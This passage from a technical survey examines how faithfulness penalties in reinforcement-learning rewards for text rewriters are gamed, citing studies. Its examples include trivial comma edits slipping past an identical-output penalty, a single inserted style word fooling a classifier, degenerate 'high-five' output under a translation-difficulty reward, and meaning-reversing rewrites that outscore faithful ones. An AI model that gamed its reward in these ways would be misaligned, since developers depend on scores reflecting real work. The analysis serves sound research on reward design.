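GRPO could strongly reward this loophole. If all 16 candidates in a group are exact copies, they all receive the same penalty and the model learns nothing from it. If one of them adds a comma and the retriever treats it the same, that candidate's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. The size of p cancels out, as λ does when every candidate has the same pass score. Training would push the model strongly towards adding commas. The rise in SAGE's ranking score suggests that many of its edits did more than this, but a developer who reuses the penalty should check for trivial edits.

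If the comparison ignored case, spacing and punctuation, adding a comma would no longer get around it. The comparison would still miss pointless one-word swaps, and a stricter rule that caught those would also catch replacing "kill" with "end".

### Faithfulness bought by copying

Summarisation has the same problem in a less obvious form. A summary that copies its words from the article has fewer chances to get something wrong, so a new method may look more faithful only because it copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built a control for this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the article. They sorted the training examples into quarters by the coverage of the human-written summaries and trained one copy of the language model BART on each quarter, without trying to improve faithfulness. Three annotators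 then judged whether the article supported each of 200 summaries per model.

The faithfulness-abstractiveness curve plots faithfulness against coverage for the four control models, where "abstractive" means written in new words. A method usefully improves faithfulness if it lies above this curve. The figures below are for Gigaword, a collection of news sentences and headlines. The values in the last column come from straight lines drawn between the control models' points.

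| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary model, all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
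| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, and DAE trains only on the words that a factual checker accepts. Neither was more faithful than a control that copied as much, although both look like clear improvements on the ordinary model. On the other dataset, a collection of how-to articles, only DAE beat such a control.

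Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying, but the Gigaword figures don't quite support this. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points. Along the curve, that much extra copying corresponds to a gain of about 0.6 points in faithfulness, whereas the method gained 3.8. The ordinary model was well below the curve, for reasons the study does not explain, and the two methods mostly closed that gap. It is safer to conclude that a developer could have done as well by training on the summaries that copy more. The methods scored about one point below the controls, but with only 600 individual judgements per model, that difference is too small to show that they were worse.

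The selector in the last row is their own proposal. From the four control models' summaries of an article, it picks the one with the most new wording that a trained checker still classifies as faithful. It copied much less than the ordinary model and was at least as faithful. When the group chose summaries using the human judgements instead of the checker, 98 per cent of the judgements on the chosen summaries were "faithful", at a coverage of only 64 per cent. Using the same judgements to choose and grade the summaries inflates the 98 per cent figure, but the result suggests that a faithful summary in fresh words was usually available and that the difficulty was in recognising it.

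### One added word

A model that only copies its input fails the style classifier, but it may pass by adding a single word. Cao, Shui and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Style Transfer*, had models rewrite medical text between the language of doctors and that of patients. They scored style with a classifier, fluency with a language model, and content with BLEU. One model received definitions of the medical terms as extra input. It instead learned to insert "doctors" into sentences for patients and "eg" into sentences for professionals, and changed almost nothing else.

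The classifier accepted over 90 per cent of the outputs made by putting style words in front of an untouched source text. Human-written versions scored 94 and 88 per cent in the two directions, and the best of the five existing systems scored only 75. The method's BLEU score was around 20, which the researchers considered good. They concluded that this trick is enough to score well on all three measures at once. They report it in a short discussion without a full table of results, so it is better evidence that the trick can work than of how well it works elsewhere.

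ControlledGen, one of the existing systems, mostly returned its input. When the task was to turn professional text into plain language, the style classifier labelled only 12 per cent of its outputs as plain, yet people gave it the highest rating of the five systems for preserving content, 3.78 out of 5. An unchanged sentence does preserve its content, so replacing BLEU with human judges would not have stopped the copying if they rated only content preservation. ControlledGen ranked near the bottom on SARI, a text simplification metric, because SARI checks which words a system added, deleted and kept against both the source and a human-written version.

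Six years later, *CoRe* (2026) described a query rewriter for commercial video search that learned to pad its source. In a pilot, it began appending clauses naming several things the user might mean. For example, "jaguar speed" might become "jaguar speed, the animal or the car". The relevance model that supplied the reward slightly favours word overlap between the query and the video. Videos that users had clicked tended to cover more of the possible meanings than those they had ignored, so the extra words raised the clicked videos' scores more. The scorer also cut off every rewrite at a maximum length, so the reward did not penalise rewrites for exceeding it.

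### Pressures against copying

Researchers who build paraphrasers have had to deal with copying from the start, since a copy is the one output that is certainly not a paraphrase. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, asked a translation model to translate English into English and mostly got the input back. They therefore charge the model for repeating runs of up to four words from the source. Each time a word would complete a run of n words, they subtract

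α · n^β

from the logarithm of its probability, with β = 4. At their middle setting, α = 0.003, a single shared word costs 0.003, which is next to nothing. A word that completes a four-word run also completes the shorter runs inside it, so it pays 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 81 + 256), or about 1.06, which cuts its probability to roughly a third. When they charged the same for runs of every length, the model avoided the source's words altogether and its sentences stopped reading naturally. The charge also covers words that differ only in capitalisation, so the model cannot escape it by writing "His" for "his".

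As the copying penalty α rose, people rated the paraphrases as less similar in meaning and less often grammatical. In one example, about developments in turnover, employment and prices, "are recorded" became "were recorded" at the highest penalty, which changed a statement about regular practice into one about the past. The penalty also applies to names, dates and quantities. In "Tenants must return both keys to Ms Patel by noon on Friday", a paraphraser should repeat the last four words, but they receive the full penalty. Even so, a good model can evidently preserve meaning well under a moderate penalty. At the middle setting, the method scored 87.5 out of 100 for meaning, against 81.0 for a purpose-built paraphraser that changed the wording equally often.

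A diversity reward pays the model for new wording instead of charging it for old. Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use

r = 0.4 · sim + 0.3 · fluency + 0.3 · diversity

where diversity is 1 minus a BLEU score between source and rewrite, counting single words and pairs. The reward pays for a different word whether or not it is the right one. A rewrite whose similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 loses 0.12, and gets all of it back if its diversity rises by 0.4.

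They limit this trade by giving no credit for similarity below 0.3 or above 0.98, and no credit for diversity when similarity is below 0.3. The lower limit excludes unrelated sentences, but it is lenient, and most of the drift described so far would score well above it. The upper limit catches copies and some near-copies that an exact-match rule would miss. It can also reject the lightest faithful edits, so a rewriter that needs to change only one word may have to change more. It still allows many edits that reverse the meaning. In Frias's audit, a rewrite that said to administer a drug instead of withholding it had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, which would receive nearly full credit here.

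Morris and colleagues had to require a similarity of at least 0.98 before people agreed that synonym swaps preserved meaning. Siddique and colleagues give no reward for similarity above 0.98. The two groups used different encoders and kinds of edit, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a system that applied both limits would allow almost no rewrites.

People rated 300 of the paraphraser's outputs at 4.09 out of 5 for similarity and 3.27 for diversity, higher than two rival systems on both. Its errors were mild, such as turning a question about the reasons for war into one about the main reason, while one rival turned a request for the best dandruff shampoo into a question about shampoo for oily skin. Siddique and colleagues did not train a version without the diversity reward, so nobody knows how much that reward distorted the meaning of the outputs.

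Krishna and colleagues instead applied both limits to the training data. They discarded pairs of sentences that shared more than half their words or three-word runs, and pairs that a trained similarity model scored below 0.7. These limits and a filter on word order cut 50 million pairs to 75,000. Using word overlap for the upper limit and a measure of meaning for the lower one seems sounder than using one cosine for both, because a restatement in different words can then easily satisfy both limits. The lower limit is still only as reliable as the similarity model.

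### The unchanged source as a baseline

Each of these pressures has drawbacks, so a developer needs to know how bad the copying problem is before adding one. The easiest way to find out is to run the unchanged source through every scorer, as if it were a rewrite, and report the results next to the system's. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) compares earlier systems' BLEU scores on restaurant and business reviews with the score for copying the input, and concludes that either the systems had not surpassed copying or BLEU alone was not a good measure of the task.

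Scores in the SAGE experiments need to be compared with the baseline of the original queries. One of the earlier methods, which Wang and colleagues retrained, scored 0.668 on HotpotQA. That is well above the 0.637 of Qwen3-4B, the model it started from, but barely above the 0.663 of the original queries.

For a pass score, the baseline also shows how many sources needed rewriting. Suppose a rewriter gets 70 of 100 requests answered, and 60 of the 100 would have been answered unchanged. If those 60 are still answered after rewriting, the rewriter fixed 10 of the 40 that needed help, or 25 per cent. Reporting the results for those 40 separately is more informative, but the developer should first give the unchanged source as many tries as the rewriter gets, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

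Under GRPO, subtracting the source's own score from each candidate's reward doesn't change the differences within the group, so it doesn't affect training. The comparison with the source's score therefore belongs in the report rather than in the reward.

A copy baseline would not have caught the model that added "doctors" to its sentences, because an exact copy scores poorly on style. A second baseline that adds one stock word of the target style to every source would catch this. If that baseline scores about as well as the trained system, the classifier is probably responding to the word, and the developer should read the outputs before training further.

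## The form of a faithfulness penalty

A faithfulness penalty is a term or rule in the reward that lowers the score of rewrites that change the meaning. Most of these penalties rely on a similarity metric, so a developer has to decide how the metric should affect the reward. A reward that keeps rising with similarity encourages copying the original, while one that only requires a minimum similarity leaves more room for the meaning to drift. Neither reliably excludes a rewrite that reverses the meaning but keeps most of the wording, because such a rewrite scores high on the metric.

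### Five formulas

In these formulas, τ is a minimum similarity, and λ and b are numbers that the developer picks:

- weighted sum: r = pass(y) + λ · sim(x, y)
- floor with a sloping penalty: r = pass(y) − λ · max(0, τ − sim(x, y))
- flat step: r = pass(y) + b if sim(x, y) ≥ τ, and pass(y) − b otherwise
- gate: r = pass(y) if sim(x, y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise
- product: r = pass(y) · sim(x, y)

In a weighted sum, each extra point of similarity raises the total by the same amount, however alike the two texts already are. Once a rewrite is faithful, the only way to increase its similarity further is to restore the source's wording.

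A sloping floor gives no extra reward for similarity above τ, so a copy scores no better on this term than a rewrite that only just reaches τ. Below τ, the penalty grows with the shortfall, so moving back towards the source reduces it. If changing more of the text raises the pass score, the optimiser will tend to settle near τ.

A flat step applies the same penalty to any shortfall. With the floor τ at 0.70, a cosine of 0.69 is penalised as much as one of 0.05, so a rewriter far below the floor gets no reward for moving closer to it. Falling below the floor lowers the reward by 2b in total. If 2b is larger than the range of the pass score, every rewrite above the floor outranks every rewrite below it, but if 2b is smaller, a high pass score can make up for the penalty.

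A gate allows no such compensation, but it gives every failed rewrite the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all the candidates fail.

When similarity is multiplied by the pass score, a gain in similarity raises the result more if the pass score is high. An extra 0.1 of similarity adds 0.09 to a rewrite with a pass score of 0.9, but only 0.01 to one with a pass score of 0.1. A copy of a refused request has a low pass score, so its perfect similarity adds little. The official detoxification score described earlier also works this way, multiplying style, similarity and fluency for each sentence.

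### Three rewrites of the Python question

This example uses invented scores for three rewrites of "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" The copy has a pass score of 0.10 and a cosine of 1.00. The faithful rewrite has scores of 0.60 and 0.80, and the reversed rewrite ("How do I stop a Python process from being killed?") has 0.95 and 0.78. For comparison, an off-topic question about the capital of France has 1.00 and 0.05. The table gives the rewards with λ = 1, τ = 0.70 and b = 0.5.

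| Form | Copy | Faithful | Reversed | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| Sloping floor | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Flat step | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Gate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The reversed rewrite ranks first in every row. The forms differ mainly in how they score the copy and the off-topic question, which receive almost equal scores under the weighted sum.

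No value of λ in the weighted sum gives the faithful rewrite the highest score. It scores higher than the copy only when λ is below 2.5 (0.60 + 0.80λ > 0.10 + λ), and higher than the reversed rewrite only when λ is above 17.5 (0.60 + 0.80λ > 0.95 + 0.78λ). The reversed rewrite scores highest until λ reaches about 3.9, and the copy scores highest after that.

A floor at 0.70 or a product removes the copy's advantage for being identical, but the reversed rewrite still ranks first. Giving similarity more weight in the product, as pass · sim^k, has the same problem as the weighted sum, because no value of k ranks the faithful rewrite first. The faithful rewrite beats the copy only if k is below about 8, and it beats the reversed rewrite only if k is above about 18.

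Raising the threshold to 0.79 would put the faithful rewrite above it and the reversed one below, so a gate would pick the right rewrite. A sloping penalty would need a λ above 35 to do the same, because the reversed rewrite falls only 0.01 short of the threshold and leads by 0.35 on the pass score. But the threshold works only because these invented cosines put the faithful rewrite slightly ahead. In Frias's audit, the scores of faithful and broken rewrites overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well. Both rewrites here would fall below the 0.98 threshold that Morris and colleagues set from human ratings.

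A developer can reliably exclude the reversed rewrite only by adding a check that detects the reversal, such as an entailment model or a language model that compares the two questions. If failing that check sets the reward to zero, the reversed rewrite gets zero and the faithful one has the highest reward, 0.60.

### Letting the program adjust the weight

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can choose the average similarity that the rewrites must reach and let the program find the weight. This is constrained optimisation:

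maximise the average of pass(y), subject to average sim(x, y) ≥ c

After each batch of rewrites, the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − average sim))

Here η is a small positive number that controls how fast the weight changes. The weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the rewrites are less similar than required and falls when they are more similar than required. The developer therefore does not have to guess how many points of pass score to give up for each point of similarity, and the weight can adjust when the right trade-off changes during training.

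At any moment, however, the reward is still a weighted sum, and no weight gives the faithful rewrite in the example the highest reward. Suppose the developer sets c at 0.80, the faithful rewrite's similarity. A model that writes ten reversed rewrites for every copy has an average similarity of exactly 0.80 and an average pass score of 0.87. A model that always writes the faithful rewrite also meets the requirement, but its pass score is only 0.60. Training therefore favours the mixture, and λ moves towards 3.9, where the copy and the reversed rewrite receive the same reward.

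The same thing can happen across sources. A rewriter can copy the easy requests, which pass anyway, and so keep the average similarity high while drifting on the hard ones. Applying the requirement to each rewrite separately would prevent this, but the requirement would then be a gate, and would again depend on the metric ranking the faithful rewrite higher.

### A step at 0.70

Zogaj and colleagues tried both a rising similarity reward and a flat step while training their model to write harder translation tests. They used this reward:

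r = r_difficulty + 0.8 · r_similarity + 0.4 · r_length + 0.5 · r_acceptability + 0.2 · r_grammar

The difficulty term is five times the fall in estimated translation quality from source to rewrite, limited to between −2 and 2. The length term heavily penalises rewrites that are less than half or more than twice the length of the source. The last two terms come from a model that judges whether sentences are acceptable English and a program that counts grammatical errors.

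In early versions, the similarity reward rose as the cosine approached 1. The model then made only minimal edits, and training collapsed sooner. The group replaced this reward with a step that gives +0.5 for a cosine of 0.70 or more and −0.5 for anything lower. A rewrite with a cosine of 0.71 now gets the same similarity reward as an exact copy, which gets no reward for difficulty.

This is the most direct evidence that a rising similarity reward causes copying under GRPO, but it is only a brief remark about preliminary runs. The group gives no figures for the earlier versions and did not run a controlled comparison that changed only the similarity term. One would expect the minimal edits from the formula, but the earlier collapse is harder to explain, and the group offers no explanation for it.

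#### Collapse with the step in place

The step did not prevent collapse. Zogaj and colleagues counted the most common pairs of adjacent words, after reducing each word to its dictionary form. In the original texts, "go to" was among the most common, with 29 occurrences. After 2,000 training steps, it was the most common, with 30, and "low key", "real deal" and "dead set" were nearly as frequent. At step 3,500, the most common pair was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times.

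One source text predicts that Guinness will lose its cool this year and ends with "Cheers to that!" At step 2,000, the model's rewrite had Guinness getting "its mojo whacked" and was still recognisably about the beer. At step 3,000, the rewrite was "high-five" repeated seven times.

The penalty may have failed to stop nonsense partly because the step is too small. A rewrite loses 0.8 of reward if its cosine falls below 0.70, but it can recover this by lowering the estimated translation quality by another 0.16. For the Guinness text, the average estimate over the two translation systems was 0.57 for the source, about 0.50 for the rewrite at step 2,000 and about 0.27 for the string of high-fives. The high-fives received about 1.15 more reward for difficulty than the step-2,000 rewrite, which is more than the whole similarity penalty. They also stayed within the permitted length. This calculation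 leaves out the grammar terms, and the group does not report the cosine.

#### Choosing when to stop

The group used the model from step 2,000. Later checkpoints mostly had even lower average COMET scores (here an estimate of translation quality without a reference), so choosing by the main training objective alone would have given a worse model. Stopping early was essential to the method, and the group chose the checkpoint by also watching grammar, naturalness, length and the variety of the output.

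These extra measures have flaws too. The naturalness score came from an untrained copy of the Llama model that does the rewriting. This copy rated the final rewrites as more natural than the originals (87 against 82 out of 100), but people rated them less natural (60 against 67). The group also chose the checkpoint using the training texts. The choice did not depend too heavily on those texts, because the same checkpoint still lowered COMET from 0.74 to 0.54 on texts from the 2024 competition, which the model had not seen in training.

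#### Gains on one estimator

Zogaj and colleagues trained four versions of the rewriter, each with a different difficulty score. One used Sentinel, a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate from the source alone. The other three used COMET scores for translations by one system, another system, or both.

| Version | Sentinel (lower is harder) | Average COMET (lower is harder) |
|---|---|---|
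| Original texts | −1.56 | 0.63 |
| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 |
| Trained on COMET, first system | −1.97 | 0.52 |
| Trained on COMET, second system | −1.91 | 0.52 |
| Trained on COMET, both systems | −1.95 | 0.48 |

The version trained on Sentinel has the best Sentinel score, but its texts are slightly easier to translate than the originals according to COMET. It tended to write very long single sentences, which apparently get high difficulty scores from Sentinel even though the translation systems handle them without much trouble. Training on COMET improved both scores, and human ratings confirmed that the translations had become worse. Averaging over two translation systems worked best, perhaps because exploiting a weakness of one system is then not enough.

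#### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

The human ratings did not cover this. The group also says that faithfulness was not an explicit objective and that the similarity term was meant to discourage collapse and reward hacking.

At least one published rewrite changes the meaning of the original. The original describes Meghan's rebranding as an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people". The rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", so she mixes with ordinary people instead of selling to them. This may not matter for a translation test, since the translators work from the new sentence, but it would matter if someone scored their work against existing translations of the old one.

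### Similarity to a hidden reference

A rising similarity reward is less likely to cause copying when the comparison text is a reference that the model never sees. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a reward to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. If s is the cosine between the output and the reference, the similarity reward is

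R_sim = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ, and 0 otherwise

They set τ at roughly the level the model had reached after a short round of ordinary training. If τ were 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 would earn half the maximum reward. Above the threshold, this reward keeps rising until s is 1, like the one Zogaj and colleagues abandoned.

When a metric compares a rewrite with its source, the highest-scoring text is the source itself, which the model can copy from its prompt without doing the task. If the metric uses a hidden reference instead, the highest-scoring text is a finished piece of work, and the model usually has to do the task to get close to it. For the Python question, the reference might be "How do I force-quit a frozen Python process?" A faithful rewrite could well be closer to this than a copy of the question, so pressure for similarity would favour the rewrite.

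Copying the source can still score well if the task changes little of the text, because the source is then already close to the reference. In the formality test by Krishna and colleagues, exact copies scored higher on similarity to the human-written rewrites than the output of either real system. Hiding the reference also does not protect against flaws in the metric. The German hotel reviews that scored well on BLEURT came from a system trained by comparing every output with a human translation. The biggest practical obstacle is still the shortage of references.

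Zhang and colleagues anticipated another loophole. Their embedding model covers several languages and places translations close together, so text that mixes languages could score well. They therefore check which scripts the output uses, and describe the check as a hard constraint. In the formula, it is only a weighted term:

R = 1.5 · R_sim + 1.0 · R_lang

where R_lang is 1 for consistent output and 0 for mixed output. A mixed text with a similarity reward of 0.9 earns 1.35, more than the 1.30 for a consistent text with a similarity reward of 0.2. Multiplying the two terms would have made the check a real gate.

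### Floors for step-by-step editing

Sloping floors can work well against crude deletion. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to edit essays, mostly by learners of English. At each step, the system inserts, deletes or replaces a short span, or leaves the sentence alone. They rewarded it for readability, predictability and grammar. The readability formula favours short sentences and short words, so deleting text is an easy way to raise the score.

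Two floors discourage this. If P is the paragraph before an edit and P′ the paragraph after it, the system subtracts

2.0 · max(0, 0.85 − cos(P, P′)) + 1.5 · max(0, 0.80 − |P′| / |P|)

where |P| is the paragraph's length. The group then trained a version without the similarity penalty.

| Result | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in readability score | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| Similarity to the original | 0.93 | 0.62 |
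| Length relative to the original | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Successful corrections | 56.2% | 18.5% |

Without the penalty, readability rose more, but the system deleted almost half the text and corrected far fewer errors. The figures for length and corrections are good evidence that the penalty stopped the deletion because, unlike the similarity figures, they do not use the same kind of embedding as the penalty.

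The penalty's effect on finer points of meaning is less clear. Three specialists rated 200 edited paragraphs at 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.5 for a 2023 version of GPT-4, but they did not rate the version without the penalty. The high rating may be due as much to the limits on editing as to the penalty, since the system can change at most five tokens at a time and make at most five edits each time it works on a paragraph.

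#### Many small changes

The floors also compare each version with the one just before it instead of with the original, so small losses can add up without any penalty. If every edit cut a paragraph to 80 per cent of its current length, five edits would leave about a third of the text, and the length penalty would still be zero.

The length floor is even weaker in this system because each deletion is small. Paragraphs in the test set average about 65 tokens, and removing five tokens leaves 92 per cent of the paragraph. Repeated deletions would go unpenalised until the paragraph had shrunk below 25 tokens. Meaning can drift in the same way, since several edits that each keep the cosine above 0.85 can together take it far below that. The reported similarity of 0.93 to the original suggests that this did not happen often, but comparing every version with the original would rule it out.

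Parkar and colleagues call their reward constrained, but its weights of 2.0 and 1.5 stay fixed throughout training, so it is an ordinary sloping floor rather than the adjustable method described above. The reward subtracts 0.05 when an attempted edit leaves the text unchanged, but nothing when the system decides to leave the sentence alone. Unlike SAGE's penalty for identical output, this rule does not push the system to alter text that is already good.

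#### Edit budgets

The limit of five edits is an edit budget, which restricts how much a rewriter may change but doesn't measure meaning. Five edits may be too few for a long paragraph full of errors and too many for a short one with a single mistake. A fixed penalty for every changed word has the same problem. At 0.1 per word, a detoxifier loses 0.1 for removing one insult and 1.0 for removing ten. The second penalty equals the whole pass score, so copying the abusive post would score at least as well as cleaning it.

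A developer can scale the charge to the size of the task:

charge = μ · d(x, y) / n(x)

where d(x, y) is the number of words the rewrite inserts, deletes or replaces, n(x) is the number that the task should require it to change, and μ sets the size of the charge. With μ = 0.1, removing all the insults now costs 0.1 for either post. For detoxification, n(x) could be the number of words that a toxicity detector flags, though the charge then inherits that detector's mistakes. Other tasks may offer no good way to estimate it.

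For the Python question, n(x) might be 1, because "kill" is the only alarming word. Replacing it with "end" changes one word and incurs a penalty of μ. The faithful rewrite used so far, "How do I force a hung Python process to terminate?", requires six changes, while the reversed rewrite requires five and so incurs a slightly smaller penalty. Inserting "not" before "kill" also reverses the meaning, with an even smaller penalty. An edit penalty discourages needless rewriting, but it is the same for a one-word correction as for a one-word reversal.

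### Gates that use a judge

A gate can use a judgement of meaning instead of a cosine. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to paraphrase factual questions so that another model would answer the paraphrase wrongly after answering the original correctly. The paraphrases are meant for testing and improving that other model's consistency. A paraphrase is useful for this only if it has the same meaning as the original, so a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, gives a yes-or-no judgement of whether it does. If it doesn't, the paraphrase gets no reward, however well it does otherwise.

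A strict gate can leave a model with little to learn from. If only one candidate in twenty earned a reward, two-thirds of GRPO groups with eight candidates would contain no success. Yu and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards only keeping the meaning and varying the wording. The second also requires the other model to answer wrongly, and gives zero reward if it answers correctly. Copying a question earns nothing in the second stage, because the other model answered all the training questions correctly and gives the same answer each time it sees the same text.

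For questions not used in training, the table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 judged that the paraphrases kept the meaning and how much their wording varied.

| Model | Kept the meaning | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| After the first stage | 80.4% | 0.86 |
| After both stages | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 98.7% | 0.48 |

Training improved both measures, while the untrained Qwen3-8B kept the meaning mostly by writing near-copies. But the same judge gated the reward and scored this test, so part of the gain could come from exploiting that judge. The final figure was 83.7 and 85.8 per cent with two other language models as judges, and 83 per cent when people checked paraphrases of 100 of the questions. These similar figures suggest that most of the paraphrases are sound, though by the human count about one in six changed the question. Nobody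 rated the untrained model's paraphrases by hand, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

In the Python example, even an unreliable judge could change the result. If it always accepted the faithful rewrite and randomly rejected the reversed one on more than 37 per cent of attempts, the reversed rewrite's average reward would drop below 0.60. Real judges, however, tend to miss particular wordings consistently, and an optimiser can learn to use those wordings.

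#### Rewarding variety only among valid rewrites

Yu and colleagues first remove paraphrases that fail the gate, then rank the rest for variety. Without the gate, nonsense would often rank as the most original. The ranking compares valid candidates with one another, not with the source, so it doesn't penalise a single copy of the source in a varied group. The second stage matters because the judge accepts copies too.

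Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use a similar rule for a different purpose. They rewrite worked solutions to maths problems into text that a model would be more likely to produce itself, so that training on them does less damage to its other abilities. A solution passes the gate if a program finds the final answer correct and a language model finds the reasoning valid. The reward is

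r = g + g · (λ₁ · r_natural + λ₂ · r_variety)

where g is 1 for a valid rewrite and 0 otherwise, and r_natural is higher for text that the original model finds more probable. The variety term measures how much each valid candidate adds to the average distance between candidates. Suppose two of three valid candidates are identical and the third is at a distance of 0.3 from both. The average distance is 0.2. Without the third it would be 0, so the third earns 0.2. Removing either duplicate would raise the average to 0.3, so the duplicates earn nothing.

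Wang and colleagues also compared the gate with a softer reward that gives credit for naturalness and variety even when a solution is invalid. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the rewrites from each version.

| Reward | Rewrites that passed the check | Maths score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 75.0% | 21.1 | 43.2 |
| Soft reward | 71.6% | 19.5 | 43.0 |
| Gate alone, without the other two terms | 78.3% | 20.1 | 39.2 |

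The gate did better than the soft reward, mainly on maths. Few studies compare two forms of reward directly, as this one does, but the comparison covers one model and the group reports no uncertainty for it. In the last row, where passing the check was the only thing rewarded, the pass rate was the highest and the general score the lowest, which shows that passing the check is not enough to make a rewrite useful.

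When a rewrite fails the check, the system keeps the original solution. Training only on the successful rewrites gave a slightly higher general score, 43.7, but lowered the maths score to 20.3, probably because it left out a quarter of the examples. A rewriter for refused requests could also return the source when every candidate fails. The user would still have no answer, but would not receive an answer to a different question. This fallback depends on the accuracy of the check, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared their judge of reasoning with human annotations.

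## What a faithfulness penalty should measure

Any faithfulness penalty needs a score for whether the rewrite kept the meaning. Cosine similarity is the usual choice, but it is a poor one because it often gives a higher score to a rewrite that reverses the meaning than to one that restates it. The fixes Frias tested failed on new texts. Developers have also tried entailment classifiers, lists of key points, encoders trained on labelled text, and language-model judges. Each misses some kinds of error, and an optimiser will tend to find rewrites that contain those errors.

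### The two directions of entailment

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text must be true if another is. A developer can use it to test whether the original entails the rewrite, or whether the rewrite entails the original. The table shows what a perfect classifier would output for four rewrites of "Tenants must return both keys to Ms Patel by noon on Friday".

| Change in the rewrite | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source |
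|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "by noon on Friday" | yes | no |
| Changes "must" to "may" | yes | no |
| Adds "and the parking permit" | no | yes |
| Changes "must" to "must not" | no | no |

Many entailment rewards test only whether the source entails the rewrite. This catches additions and reversals but doesn't penalise omissions, because a true statement usually stays true when it loses a detail. A shorter, vaguer rewrite also contains fewer claims that could fail the test. Testing whether the rewrite entails the source as well catches changes such as a missing deadline or a weakened obligation.

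Entailment applies to statements, so it must be adapted for requests. One option is to convert each question into a statement about the user. "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" becomes "The user wants to know how to end a Python process that will not stop", and the reversed rewrite becomes "The user wants to know how to protect a Python process from being killed". Neither statement entails the other. However, the conversion can go wrong, and most entailment classifiers were trained on few sentences of this kind.

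### An entailment reward for summaries

The fullest test of a one-way entailment reward comes from summarisation, which requires leaving things out. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5 language models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The training collection, XSum, uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so models trained on XSum learn to add unsupported details.

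The group first trained a model on XSum in the ordinary way, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward for a summary y of an article x was

r = (1 − α) · log P(x entails y) + α · Σ log(p_start / p_now)

P is the probability from an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. The sum is the KL penalty. It compares each summary token's probability under the starting model with its probability under the current one, and it is negative when training has made the summary more likely. The weight α sets how strongly the reward penalises moving away from the starting model.

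They tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. The second version also used a lower sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random. Raters then judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters per summary, and had to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

| Measure | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the reward's classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, by raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
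| Covers what matters, by raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, by raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

#### A real gain and an inflated level

At α = 0.1, the classifier's figure rose by 30.7 points and the raters' figure by 29.3, so almost none of the gain came from exploiting the classifier. The capture index is about 0.05, far below the values of 0.41 to 0.66 in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. A separate metric, which generates questions about a summary and checks the answers against the article, rose from 41.1 to 54.8. Using the same classifier only to filter the training data raised the raters' figure to just 31.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning.

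The reward tracked improvement well in this experiment but greatly understated how many summaries were still unsupported. The classifier overstated the share of supported summaries by 36.6 points before training and 38.1 points after. A developer who read its final score of 94.7 per cent as a measure of quality would think the problem nearly solved, when raters still rejected more than two in five summaries.

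More training against the same classifier could not have fixed many of the remaining errors, because the classifier already accepted them. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries at α = 0.1, and 28 of those 39 contained a small unsupported detail, usually a name, number, place or role. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The classifier accepted most such summaries, and Roit and colleagues suspect it relied on facts from its training rather than on the article.

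The near-equal margins may also be partly luck. At α = 0.2, the classifier's figure rose by 19.2 points and the raters' by only 11.7, which gives a capture index of 0.39. Each human figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the two indices may not really differ. Still, it isn't safe to assume that an entailment score will always overstate quality by a constant amount.

#### Shorter summaries and more copying

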